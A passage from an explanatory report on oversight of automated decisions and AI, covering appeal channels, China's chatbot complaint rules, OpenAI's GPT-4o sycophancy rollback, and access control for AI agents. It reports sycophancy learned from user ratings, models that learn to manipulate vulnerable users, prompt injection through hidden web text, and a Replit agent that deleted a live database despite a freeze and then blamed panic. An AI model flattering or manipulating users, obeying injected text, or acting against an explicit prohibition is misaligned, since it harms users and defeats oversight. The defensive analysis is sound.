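Participants in these experiments knew little about the candidates beyond what the system also had, their decisions had no consequences, and nobody wrote in to say that the machine was wrong. They were more like the employee who reads the flag on 1 March than the one who reads the courier's complaint on 3 March. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on the first employee, but weaker evidence about the second.

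Field evidence is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied staff who screened calls to a child protection hotline using a risk score. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account as well as the score, much as the doctor who dismissed the potassium reminder had the test result in the chart.

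A broader comparison supports this. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both where people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Adding a reviewer to a system that outperforms him can therefore make decisions worse. He is most useful where he has information that the system lacks, and an appeal is an easy way to give it to him.

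Reviewers are thus more likely to correct errors when they have time, authority and independent information. The directive does most for authority, giving overseers the power to override decisions and protecting them from dismissal for using it. It is vaguer about time, requiring only "sufficient human resources". An employee who has to close 200 cases in an eight-hour shift has under two and a half minutes for each, and could miss errors despite being competent and protected. The directive does not address independent information, although the worker can supply some through the contact person or the request for review. A platform could go further by having a second employee write down a view of the evidence before seeing the software's score.

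### Measuring an appeal channel

A platform can have a contact person, a form and a two-week deadline and still reject every appeal. To judge whether the process works, it would help an outsider to know how long people wait, how many decisions the platform overturns, and whether it removes the causes of the wrong ones.

Response time should be measured from the suspension, when the worker's income stops. An average can hide the worst cases. If a platform answers nine workers in two days and a tenth in 40, the average is 5.8 days, which is within the limit. Counting the replies that took more than two weeks would show the tenth worker's delay.

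The share of suspensions overturned on appeal does not show how many wrongful suspensions reviewers catch. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 appeals and overturn 200 suspensions, all of them correctly. On the first, 250 of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong, so reviewers caught 80% of the errors. On the second, 600 were wrong, so reviewers caught a third. Both platforms report that they overturned 20%. An outsider could distinguish them by re-examining a random sample of the appeals each platform rejected. About 6% of the rejections would be wrong on the first platform and 50% on the second.

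The same check should cover people who never appealed, because some will have found other work or assumed nobody would read a complaint. Platforms could also test reviewers with invented cases whose correct answers they already know, much as administrators can test an audit log with planted files.

To find out whether it is fixing the causes of its errors, the platform has to record why it overturned each decision and count how often the same error recurs. If it reopened 30 accounts in February because of bad location readings, and another 30 in April for the same reason, the appeals channel is helping individuals, but people are still being wrongly suspended under the same rule. This measure is the hardest to improve by granting more appeals, because a platform that overturns every decision still has to explain why the errors continue.

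Platforms can include these figures in the evaluations the directive requires. At least every two years, they must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions with the involvement of workers' representatives, and give the representatives the results. The directive doesn't specify which figures an evaluation must contain, so representatives will have to ask for these.

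## User ratings and complaints in consumer chatbots

Most chatbot feedback, unlike a courier's appeal against a suspension, does not get a reply. When a user clicks the thumbs-down under an answer, the company may count the click or use it to train the next version of the model. It can collect millions of ratings without dealing with any individual user's problem. China requires chatbot providers to answer complaints. In the United States, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because of a fault that training on user ratings had helped cause.

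### China's duty to answer complaints

In July 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other authorities issued interim measures for generative AI services (US Library of Congress, 2023). The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 (English text in the legal database CYRILLA) requires providers to make it easy to file complaints and reports, and to publish how they handle them and how long they take to respond.

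The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is a recommendation, but it is meant to support the registration of AI services, so a provider that ignores it takes a risk. The standard requires providers to accept complaints by at least one route, such as telephone, email or a chat window, and to set handling rules and a time limit. They also need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, whose duties include collecting and analysing outside complaints.

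The standard goes further for complaints about copyright and other intellectual property. The provider must update its policy in response to them. Under the annex, an assessor can check this by opening the service to see whether it displays the complaint channel, then looking in the provider's records for evidence that complaints changed the policy. The clause on general complaints contains nothing similar, although the same check would work there.

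China's newest rules cover human-like interaction services, which imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional contact. A typical example is an app that plays the user's girlfriend or late grandfather. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and add to the 2023 measures, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or question-answering tools unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

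| | 2023 measures, Article 15 | GB/T 45654-2025, clause 6.4 | July 2026 rules, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Easy access for complaints and reports | One or more of telephone, email, chat window, text message or similar | Convenient, effective entry points for users' appeals and for complaints and reports from the public |
| Procedure | Provider publishes it | Provider sets it | Provider makes it clear |
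| Time limit | Provider chooses and publishes it | Provider chooses it | Provider chooses it and makes it clear |

None of the three sets a deadline in days. A companion app could promise an answer within five days or within sixty and claim to comply either way, though the July rules also require providers to act promptly, which gives the regulator some grounds to object to sixty. Platform workers in the EU are entitled to a reply within two weeks. The Chinese rules require the provider to report the result but don't entitle the user to reasons or compensation.

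Publishing a time limit still helps. Suppose a woman complains that a companion app keeps sending messages to her father, who has dementia, after he has tried to log out. If the provider has promised a reply within ten days and hasn't sent one, she can show on the eleventh day that it broke its own rule, without arguing about what "promptly" means. She doesn't use the app, but the complaint duty also covers the public. Adults whom the software has mistaken for minors may need the channel too. The July rules require providers to identify minors, switch them to a restricted mode, and offer a way to appeal.

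The July rules require a provider to carry out a safety assessment before it launches an anthropomorphic AI service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The assessment must cover how the provider receives and resolves complaints, and it goes to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports every year. A provider could still describe its procedure without saying how many complaints it left unanswered, so the regulator would have to ask for those figures.

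### What the regulators have enforced

Chinese regulators often act against AI services. Between April and 21 June 2025 they dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules (The Star, *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, 2025). In April 2026 the CAC penalised CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, partly under the 2023 measures, for failing to label AI-generated content properly (TechNode, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content*, 2026). Regulators in Chongqing penalised a platform that lacked the required security and moderation systems and whose chat function had produced prohibited material (MLex, *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content*, 2025).

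These penalties concern labelling, security and content, not unanswered complaints, so it is hard to say how seriously providers take their duty to answer them. An official can see a missing label by opening the app, but the regulator learns of a missed deadline only if the person who complained reports it.

In June 2026 the reporting centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a special section for reports about AI, with a telephone hotline and a website. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area* reprints the notice, which lists 14 types of violation, including unregistered models, poisoned training data, impersonation and harm to minors. Failing to answer a complaint is not listed, although it might fit under the last type, a general heading for violations by AI products and services.

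The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a provider that breaks the July rules first gets a warning and an order to correct the fault. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company would worry more about the regulator's power to suspend new registrations or stop the service.

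### From a complaint to a training signal

The Chinese rules also affect the use of feedback for training. Under GB/T 45654-2025, users must be able to stop a provider from training on what they type, and if the switch is in a menu, they must be able to reach it within four clicks. The July rules forbid companion services to train on sensitive personal information from conversations without the user's separate consent. Neither provision mentions ratings, but a thumbs-down is useful for training mainly together with the question and answer it refers to, so withholding the conversation removes most of the rating's value for training.

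Two OpenAI accounts of the failed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, describe how the company uses ratings. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and the more detailed *Expanding on sycophancy* three days later. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, whether or not they are right.

A chatbot first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to many prompts, software scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which might include an estimate of which answer a careful human judge would prefer and a check on whether the answer follows the company's rules. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

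The company had a sensible reason to add user ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users know better than hired judges whether a recipe worked or a program ran.

### How rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose a man asks a chatbot what it thinks of his plan to quit his job and open a restaurant. A candid answer points out that his budget omits rent, while a flattering one calls the plan bold and inspiring. Both contain some useful advice. OpenAI has not published its scores or weights, so the numbers here are invented.

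| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When user ratings have a weight of 10%, training makes the candid answer more likely. At 40%, it makes the flattering answer more likely, even though the main signal and the users' preferences haven't changed. The switch happens at one third. An engineer who raised the weight from 10% to 30% would still see the candid answer ahead, and might conclude that another small increase was safe.

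Nobody in this example wants a dishonest chatbot. The man clicks thumbs-up because he is pleased, and he has no way of knowing about the rent. But his rating is the same whether the answer pleased him because it was right or because it agreed with him. Over many prompts, the model learns to agree because agreement raises the score. The same weights produce every answer, so it also agrees in conversations that nobody rated, including with a user who is angry at her sister or afraid that her doctor is lying to her.

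OpenAI gave a similar explanation. It said the new signal and the other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first account, the company said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and the company thought each change might have played a part. So the ratings are a likely cause of the flattery, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of it they caused.

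### What OpenAI knew before the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the model on prepared prompts without users. Its own experts also talk to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Finally, a small number of users try the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

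OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, testers had been told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit instruction to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable figures from many users, despite the vague warning from a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

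The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. The update had been trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the test largely checked whether the training had worked. If approval is a poor guide to quality, it distorts both the training and the test, and testing with more users doesn't correct this. The testers' impression was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval.

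OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. Users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering, and many posted examples. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company treated as a risk to people's mental health. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

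Users' written complaints could expose within a weekend a fault that their ratings had helped to cause. A person who writes that ChatGPT praised a terrible idea has described the fault, and others can check for it in their own conversations. A thumbs-down on the same answer might mean that it was too long.

OpenAI then said it would train the model to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions, and give users more control over the model's manner. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics were good, and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. The testing changes look more useful, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who has come to rely on a chatbot that always agrees with them may be satisfied for years.

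China's July rules prohibit companion services from catering excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. The GPT-4o update might not have violated such a ban, since a few days of flattery would rarely damage a relationship, and the rules may not apply to general assistants at all.

### What researchers have found since

Later work suggests the problem extended beyond one update. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

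They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions after brief conversations, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered. But people can give higher ratings to advice that makes them less willing to settle a conflict, as in the restaurant example.

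Average ratings can also hide harm to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. A tester who chats with such a model as an ordinary user would find nothing wrong. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so the result is more a warning about training on user approval than a measurement of any product.

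When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in its own tests the new model gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts written to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested because they missed its warmth. Within days, OpenAI restored the older model for paying users, and it did not withdraw it again until February 2026. In April 2025, users had complained that the same model flattered them. Both groups gave honest feedback, and a company that simply followed the louder one would have changed direction twice in four months.

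### Reports from outside researchers

Some faults are too technical or too rare for ordinary users to report. In 2023, researchers found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Few users would try this by chance, and one who did might mistake a real phone number for random digits.

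A researcher who looks for such faults risks losing the account, because providers' terms often ban the kind of testing required, and could in principle face a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, adapts the practice of software security to this problem. They propose:

- a standard form for AI flaw reports, together with rules of conduct for researchers;
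- disclosure programmes at providers that accept a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who test in good faith;
- a shared body that passes each report to everyone it concerns.

The third proposal reflects the fact that a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats those of others, and that many products are built on the same model. If a researcher reports a flaw only to the company where she found it, the other companies remain exposed. In the Copilot case, Microsoft repaired the log after receiving Korman's report but had no plans to tell its customers, whom a shared body could have informed.

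The promise of legal protection is the most disputed part, since someone has to decide what good faith means. If the provider decides, it can withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it. If the definition is loose, someone who steals data can claim to have been testing. Security programmes usually handle this with conditions that a third party can check, such as stopping as soon as the researcher reaches personal data, keeping none of it, and giving the company time to repair the fault. These conditions work well for data leaks but less well for harmful answers, because a researcher who wants to show that a model gives dangerous instructions has to obtain some.

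The largest providers now run programmes, but with narrower scope than Longpre and colleagues wanted:

| Provider | Programme | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rewards for security faults since 2023, and a separate public programme for safety faults, such as hijacked AI agents, since March 2026 | General jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards, are excluded, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons |
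| Anthropic | Rewards since August 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous subjects | Began by invitation only |
| Google | Rewards for AI security faults, in a dedicated programme since October 2025 | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which users should report inside the product |
| Microsoft | Rewards for security faults in Copilot | Focuses on security |

Google's reason for its limit is defensible. Its engineers need the full conversation, the model version and many similar examples to correct a pattern of bad answers, and the product can send these automatically. But the limit leaves researchers with the same feedback button as everyone else and no promise of a reply.

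If a researcher had reported GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, the report would not have fitted any of these programmes well, because flattery gives nobody access to data and breaks no safeguard. Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" broadly enough to cover it, which is a practical argument for their wider scope.

### The people who don't press the button

Ratings and complaints come from people who choose to give them. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for legal advice and 200 of them rate the answer, 180 with a thumbs-up. The approval rate is 90%. If 3,000 of the 9,800 who didn't rate it were dissatisfied, the true rate is about 70%, but the company can't tell this from the ratings. Some of the 3,000 may have closed the app and never come back.

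A company can correct for some of the bias in voluntary ratings by asking a random sample of users. If it chose 400 of 10,000 users and all of them replied, its estimate would normally fall within about five percentage points of the true figure. In practice many wouldn't reply, so the company would have to follow up with them or compare their use of the product with that of the people who did. A sample also shows which users are missing from the ratings. If older users rarely click but often report confusion when asked, the company has been training its model mostly on younger users' preferences.

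Surveys miss harms that users haven't noticed. The man with the restaurant plan would tell the company that the answer was excellent, learn about the rent some months later, and might never connect it with the chatbot. Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a user's new certainty would also harm the friend or partner he no longer wanted to make up with, who never saw the advice and so couldn't rate it.

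China's July rules require a provider to intervene, without waiting for a complaint, when it detects that a user is clearly about to harm himself, and to contact his guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Intervention can reach someone who would never complain, but it requires software to monitor intimate conversations for signs of distress, and a false alarm reveals those conversations to a relative.

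Flattery is easier to look for without monitoring users or collecting their ratings. A tester can describe the same quarrel twice, once as the husband and once as the wife, and ask each time who was right. If the model sides with whoever is asking, at least one of the answers is flattery. The test needs many different quarrels and a fresh set for each new version, because a model trained on the old set might pass it and still flatter users in other quarrels.

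## Guidance on identity and permissions for AI agents

If a chatbot wrongly praises a man's restaurant plan, he still has to sign the lease himself, but an AI agent with access to his email and bank account could accept the lease and pay the deposit. An agent's permissions therefore matter as much as its answers. The most detailed official guidance on those permissions is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May.

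### Why agents strain access control built for people

Suppose Marta, an engineer in Munich, wants an agent to book her a train and a hotel for a conference in Vienna. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026 about early mistakes with agents, reports that this has become common. People also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. Either way, the agent can do everything Marta can, including opening her payslips, and the log records its actions as hers. If it books the wrong week, no one can tell from the log whether she or the agent chose the date.

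Agents also choose their own steps. An administrator can list the permissions a program needs to fetch credit histories, because the program does the same thing every time. An agent told to find a cheap and sensible trip might compare trains, look up flights, open the expenses policy or write a short program to sort the prices. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Broad access keeps an agent from getting stuck, but NIST warns that an agent with such access may end up deleting whole datasets, and that even a tightly restricted one may find forgotten credentials and use them.

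The travel agent may also pass the hotel search to a second agent, which may call a third, and each handover makes it harder to tell who authorized a request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that anyone who compromises an agent can affect other agents that fully trust it.

Finally, agents read text that strangers have written, and a language model has no dependable way to separate instructions from information. It receives Marta's request and the contents of a hotel's web page as one stream of text. If the hotel hides a sentence in the page telling AI agents to ignore the budget and book the suite, the agent may do so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agencies recommend filters and a clear order of priority among instructions, but they expect input controls to only partly solve the problem.

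### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for someone who lacks it. Suppose a company's calendar agent can read everyone's diary to arrange meetings. An employee who can't open his colleague's diary asks the agent why she is busy on Friday at four, and the agent looks up the entry and tells him. The diary system checked the agent's permission to read the entry, but neither the system nor the agent checked the employee's.

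The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit log looks normal because every entry correctly names a trusted agent.

The usual rule is to let an agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. A calendar agent, for example, can then read only the calendars that the user could open. Microsoft 365 Copilot gets a similar result by searching with the user's permissions. The rule works only if the agent passes on the user's identity with every request, which it can't do if it uses one shared account for everyone.

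The rule doesn't stop prompt injection, though. When a hotel's page redirects Marta's agent, the request still comes from a session she started, and she is allowed to email her diary to anyone. The permission therefore has to depend on the task as well as the person. NIST published ten design principles for agent identity in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy takes several of them together: explicit delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request.

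### What the guidance asks and how far it has got

The agencies' guidance is final and voluntary. Its strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests that before automating a tedious, low-value process, a company should consider abolishing it.

NIST's concept paper consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent should prove its authority, how to tie its actions to a human authorisation, and how to make its log tamper-proof. It also lists existing standards that might help. The possible uses it describes include agents that take security actions and agents that deploy software. Booth and colleagues accept that the security use carries elevated risk. These uses would fit the advice to keep agents to low-risk work only if NIST's work produces controls good enough for them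 to count as low-risk.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the October principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists it as soliciting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project will produce a practice guide with example systems built in NIST's laboratories. In September, NIST (2026) finalised related guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

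The planned control overlays are further behind. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for one kind of system. An overlay for agents could turn general advice into numbered controls that an auditor can check. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents, but still calls both "proposed". Its only downloadable outline, from January 2026, concerns predictive AI. NIST renamed the project on 20 October because an executive order now requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so anyone looking for the agent overlays has to search for "SI agents".

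### A booking, step by step

Marta's employer starts by registering the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys, and want the company to keep a registry and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, adds that each identity needs its own lifecycle and accountability, so somebody at the company has to be responsible for the travel agent and remove it from the registry when the company stops using it. To prove the agent's identity, its software signs a fresh message with the agent's secret key. The identity belongs to this deployed agent, so a second agent built on the same language model has a different one.

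Marta then delegates the task. She logs in to the company's identity service as herself and agrees that the agent may look for trains. The service gives the agent a token, a short signed message that other services accept as proof of permission, and her password never reaches the agent. This builds on OAuth, an established standard that Booth and colleagues propose to apply to agents. The token might contain:

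| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity service |
| On behalf of | Marta |
| Used by | Travel agent 07 |
| Accepted by | The rail booking service only |
| Permission | Search for trains between Munich and Vienna, 8 to 11 June |
| Valid | 12 April 2027, 10:00 to 10:15 |

The token's narrow scope and short life limit what a thief can do with it. NIST describes agents that instead carry fixed keys, which give broad access to a service and work for whoever holds them. Owners often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, as DeepSeek did. If a key lasts a year and leaks on a random day, the thief has about six months on average to use it, unless someone notices. A thief who steals Marta's token at 10:05 can only search for trains to Vienna, and only for ten minutes. An extension to OAuth called DPoP makes even that difficult, because the sender has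 to prove with each request that it holds a secret key that isn't in the token.

When the model produces a request to use a tool, ordinary software outside the model compares the request with the token and the company's rules, then forwards or refuses it. The agencies call this software a policy decision point and want it to check every request, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses permissions that a customer support agent received at start-up to reach account functions that should have required a new check.

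Marta's agent might make these calls:

| Time | Requested action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Read Marta's diary for 8 to 11 June | Allow | She agreed to this |
| 10:02 | Search for trains | Allow | The rail token covers it |
| 10:03 | Open a hotel's web page | Allow | The task needs it |
| 10:04 | Email the diary entries to an outside address | Refuse | No permission to send email |
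| 10:06 | Buy a return ticket, €118, no refund | Ask Marta | Irreversible |
| 10:09 | Buy the same ticket | Allow | She has approved it |

The hotel's page contained hidden text that told AI agents to send the guest's diary to the hotel. A better model might have ignored it, as might the same model on another day. The decision at 10:04 doesn't depend on whether the model ignores the text, because the checking software never reads the hotel's page. Biometric Update quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient", where guardrails are safeguards meant to stop a model from misbehaving in the first place.

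The purchase needs approval because the rail company won't refund the ticket. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need a human. They suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of steps that need approval include resetting systems and deleting critical records, and they want a person to review any request to delete a log.

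The checking software should compose the approval request from the details of the purchase, because an agent writing its own request could leave out the words "no refund". Once Marta agrees, the identity service issues a second token for that one purchase, which the agencies call a just-in-time credential. If the agent then tries to buy a ticket for another day, the rail service refuses because the token doesn't cover it. If Marta is in a meeting until noon, the 15-minute limit isn't a problem, because the purchase token doesn't exist until she replies.

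The checking software writes the log entry because an agent that reported its own actions, as in Zhang's log, could omit or misdescribe one. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs. The entry for 10:09 names travel agent 07 as the actor and Marta as the person it acted for. It also records the model version, the ticket, the token's reference number, her approval and the rail company's booking number. The entry needs both names because Marta's alone would make her appear responsible for a choice she may not have made, and the agent's alone wouldn't show whose authority it had used. The log should also include the refused email.

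### Handing work on and taking permission back

Suppose the travel agent has permission to spend up to €400 on a hotel and passes the search to another agent. As a basic rule, permission may shrink at each handover but never grow. The hotel agent might get permission to reserve one room for up to €400, but not to read the diary or buy train tickets. The agencies also want each handover to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, so that an investigator can trace the permission back to Marta. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry this information through a chain of agents.

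Narrowing each grant isn't enough if the first agent can make several. If it gives three hotel agents permission to spend €400 each, no grant is wider than the first agent's own, but Marta could end up with three rooms and a bill of €1,200. To prevent that, something has to keep a running total for the whole task. The individual tokens can't do this because none of them contains information about the others.

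At 10:12 Marta's manager cancels the trip and she withdraws her permission. A service that checks every request with the company will refuse the next one. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time because this is faster, and they would keep accepting it until 10:15. Revocation can therefore take as long as the token's lifetime to work everywhere. The company must also revoke the hotel agent's token, which it can do only if it recorded the handover. Revocation doesn't return the €118, so the irreversible step needed approval beforehand.

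### The Replit database

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database because its permissions allowed something that its instructions prohibited. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, an online service where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin, who posted his exchanges with the agent on X, had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. It nevertheless ran commands that emptied the database holding the application's real data, including records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

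The agent then wrote that he couldn't undo the deletion, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated this claim. A model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, so the claim is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction that reached the model as text, alongside his earlier requests, the program's code and the results of previous commands. The model's next action depended on all of that text together, so repeating the instruction in capitals makes the right action more likely but can't guarantee it. If the agent's database account had been given permission only to read data, the database would have refused the deletion whatever the model produced.

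The agencies' guidance gives an invented example in which an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs software updates to also "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes them because it can write to every file. This employee requested the deletion, whereas Lemkin's instruction prohibited it, but both agents could delete the data and nothing outside the model stopped them.

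Within days, Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. The main change was to automatically separate development databases, where an agent can experiment, from production databases. This changes the agent's permissions, and it would have prevented the loss if the agent had no credentials for the production databases. Masad also announced work on staging environments, which are copies of an application for testing changes before release, and on a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. Replit already had backups that could restore a project with one click. It also began to make the agent search the company's documentation, which may improve the model's choices but is closer to a better instruction than to a limit on what the agent can do.

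Even with separation, the new version of an application must eventually reach the real data, which often means changing the production database. Somebody must then grant the permission that the separation removed. Replit can take a backup first, then make the grant brief and limit it to one reviewed change, much like Marta's token for a single ticket. If users give the agent permanent access to production because the extra step annoys them, they have the same setup Lemkin started with.

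### Approval requests that nobody reads

Lemkin's freeze amounted to a rule that a human must approve every change. Enforcing that rule with software would have protected his database, but a company that does this for every action creates what NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it to a known attack on logins, in which a thief with a stolen password sends the owner repeated confirmation requests until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that asks too often can train people to do the same.

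If an agent asks an employee for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, he sees a harmful one about once every 20 working days. Spending 20 seconds reading each request would take him almost 17 minutes a day and, for weeks at a time, would not change the outcome. If he stopped reading them, the log would still record his approvals, so it would show that a human had authorised the harmful action when nobody had really considered it. People who see too many approval requests accept them, just as doctors who see too many alerts dismiss them, because that is the quickest way back to work.

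Neither the agencies nor NIST gives figures on how often people approve agents' requests without reading them. A company could measure this by inserting requests that look harmful, with the requested actions disabled, and counting how many are approved.

Asking for approval less often helps if the company chooses the right steps to ask about. If only two of the 50 daily requests concern something irreversible, reading those two takes 40 seconds. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance. Marta would approve one return ticket up to €200 and one room up to €400, and the software would stop anything outside the plan. She decides once, while she is thinking about the trip. But she doesn't yet know which hotel it will be, so a plan suits refundable bookings better than non-refundable ones.

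The agencies suggest having several agents agree on decisions of moderate importance, and also requiring human approval when the stakes are high. This reduces requests for human approval, but agents that run on the same model and read the same misleading web page may well make the same mistake, so their agreement can be much less reliable than agreement among independent people.

Attackers can also exploit approval requests. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used method of connecting agents to tools, an agent can stop and ask the user for more information. An employee who is used to answering these requests may type in a password, which would let the agent act as her. The protocol warns against using this function to collect sensitive information.

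### Tracing an agent across organisations

Marta arrives in Vienna and the hotel has no booking in her name. Her employer's log shows that the travel agent handed the task to a hotel agent, which reported success. The booking platform that runs the hotel agent has its own log, and so does the hotel. To find the error, somebody has to match the entries in all three. The bank in the loan example controlled all its own logs, but these three companies would have to agree on a reference number, store it and pass it along with every request. They would also have to agree on how to name an agent and the person behind it.

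They have few shared formats for doing so. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, although several efforts were converging. Biometric Update says NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten of its principles. NIST's project starts inside single enterprises, where one organisation controls the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This order is sensible, since companies have to solve the problem internally before they can solve it together, but it leaves out Marta's situation.

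Consumers are worse off than employees. If Marta were planning a holiday, no company would run an identity service for her agent, and the rail operator might be unable to tell the agent from her. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials tied to a user, but that the work is at an early stage. The post argues that using an agent securely has to be easy, or people will go on sharing their passwords.

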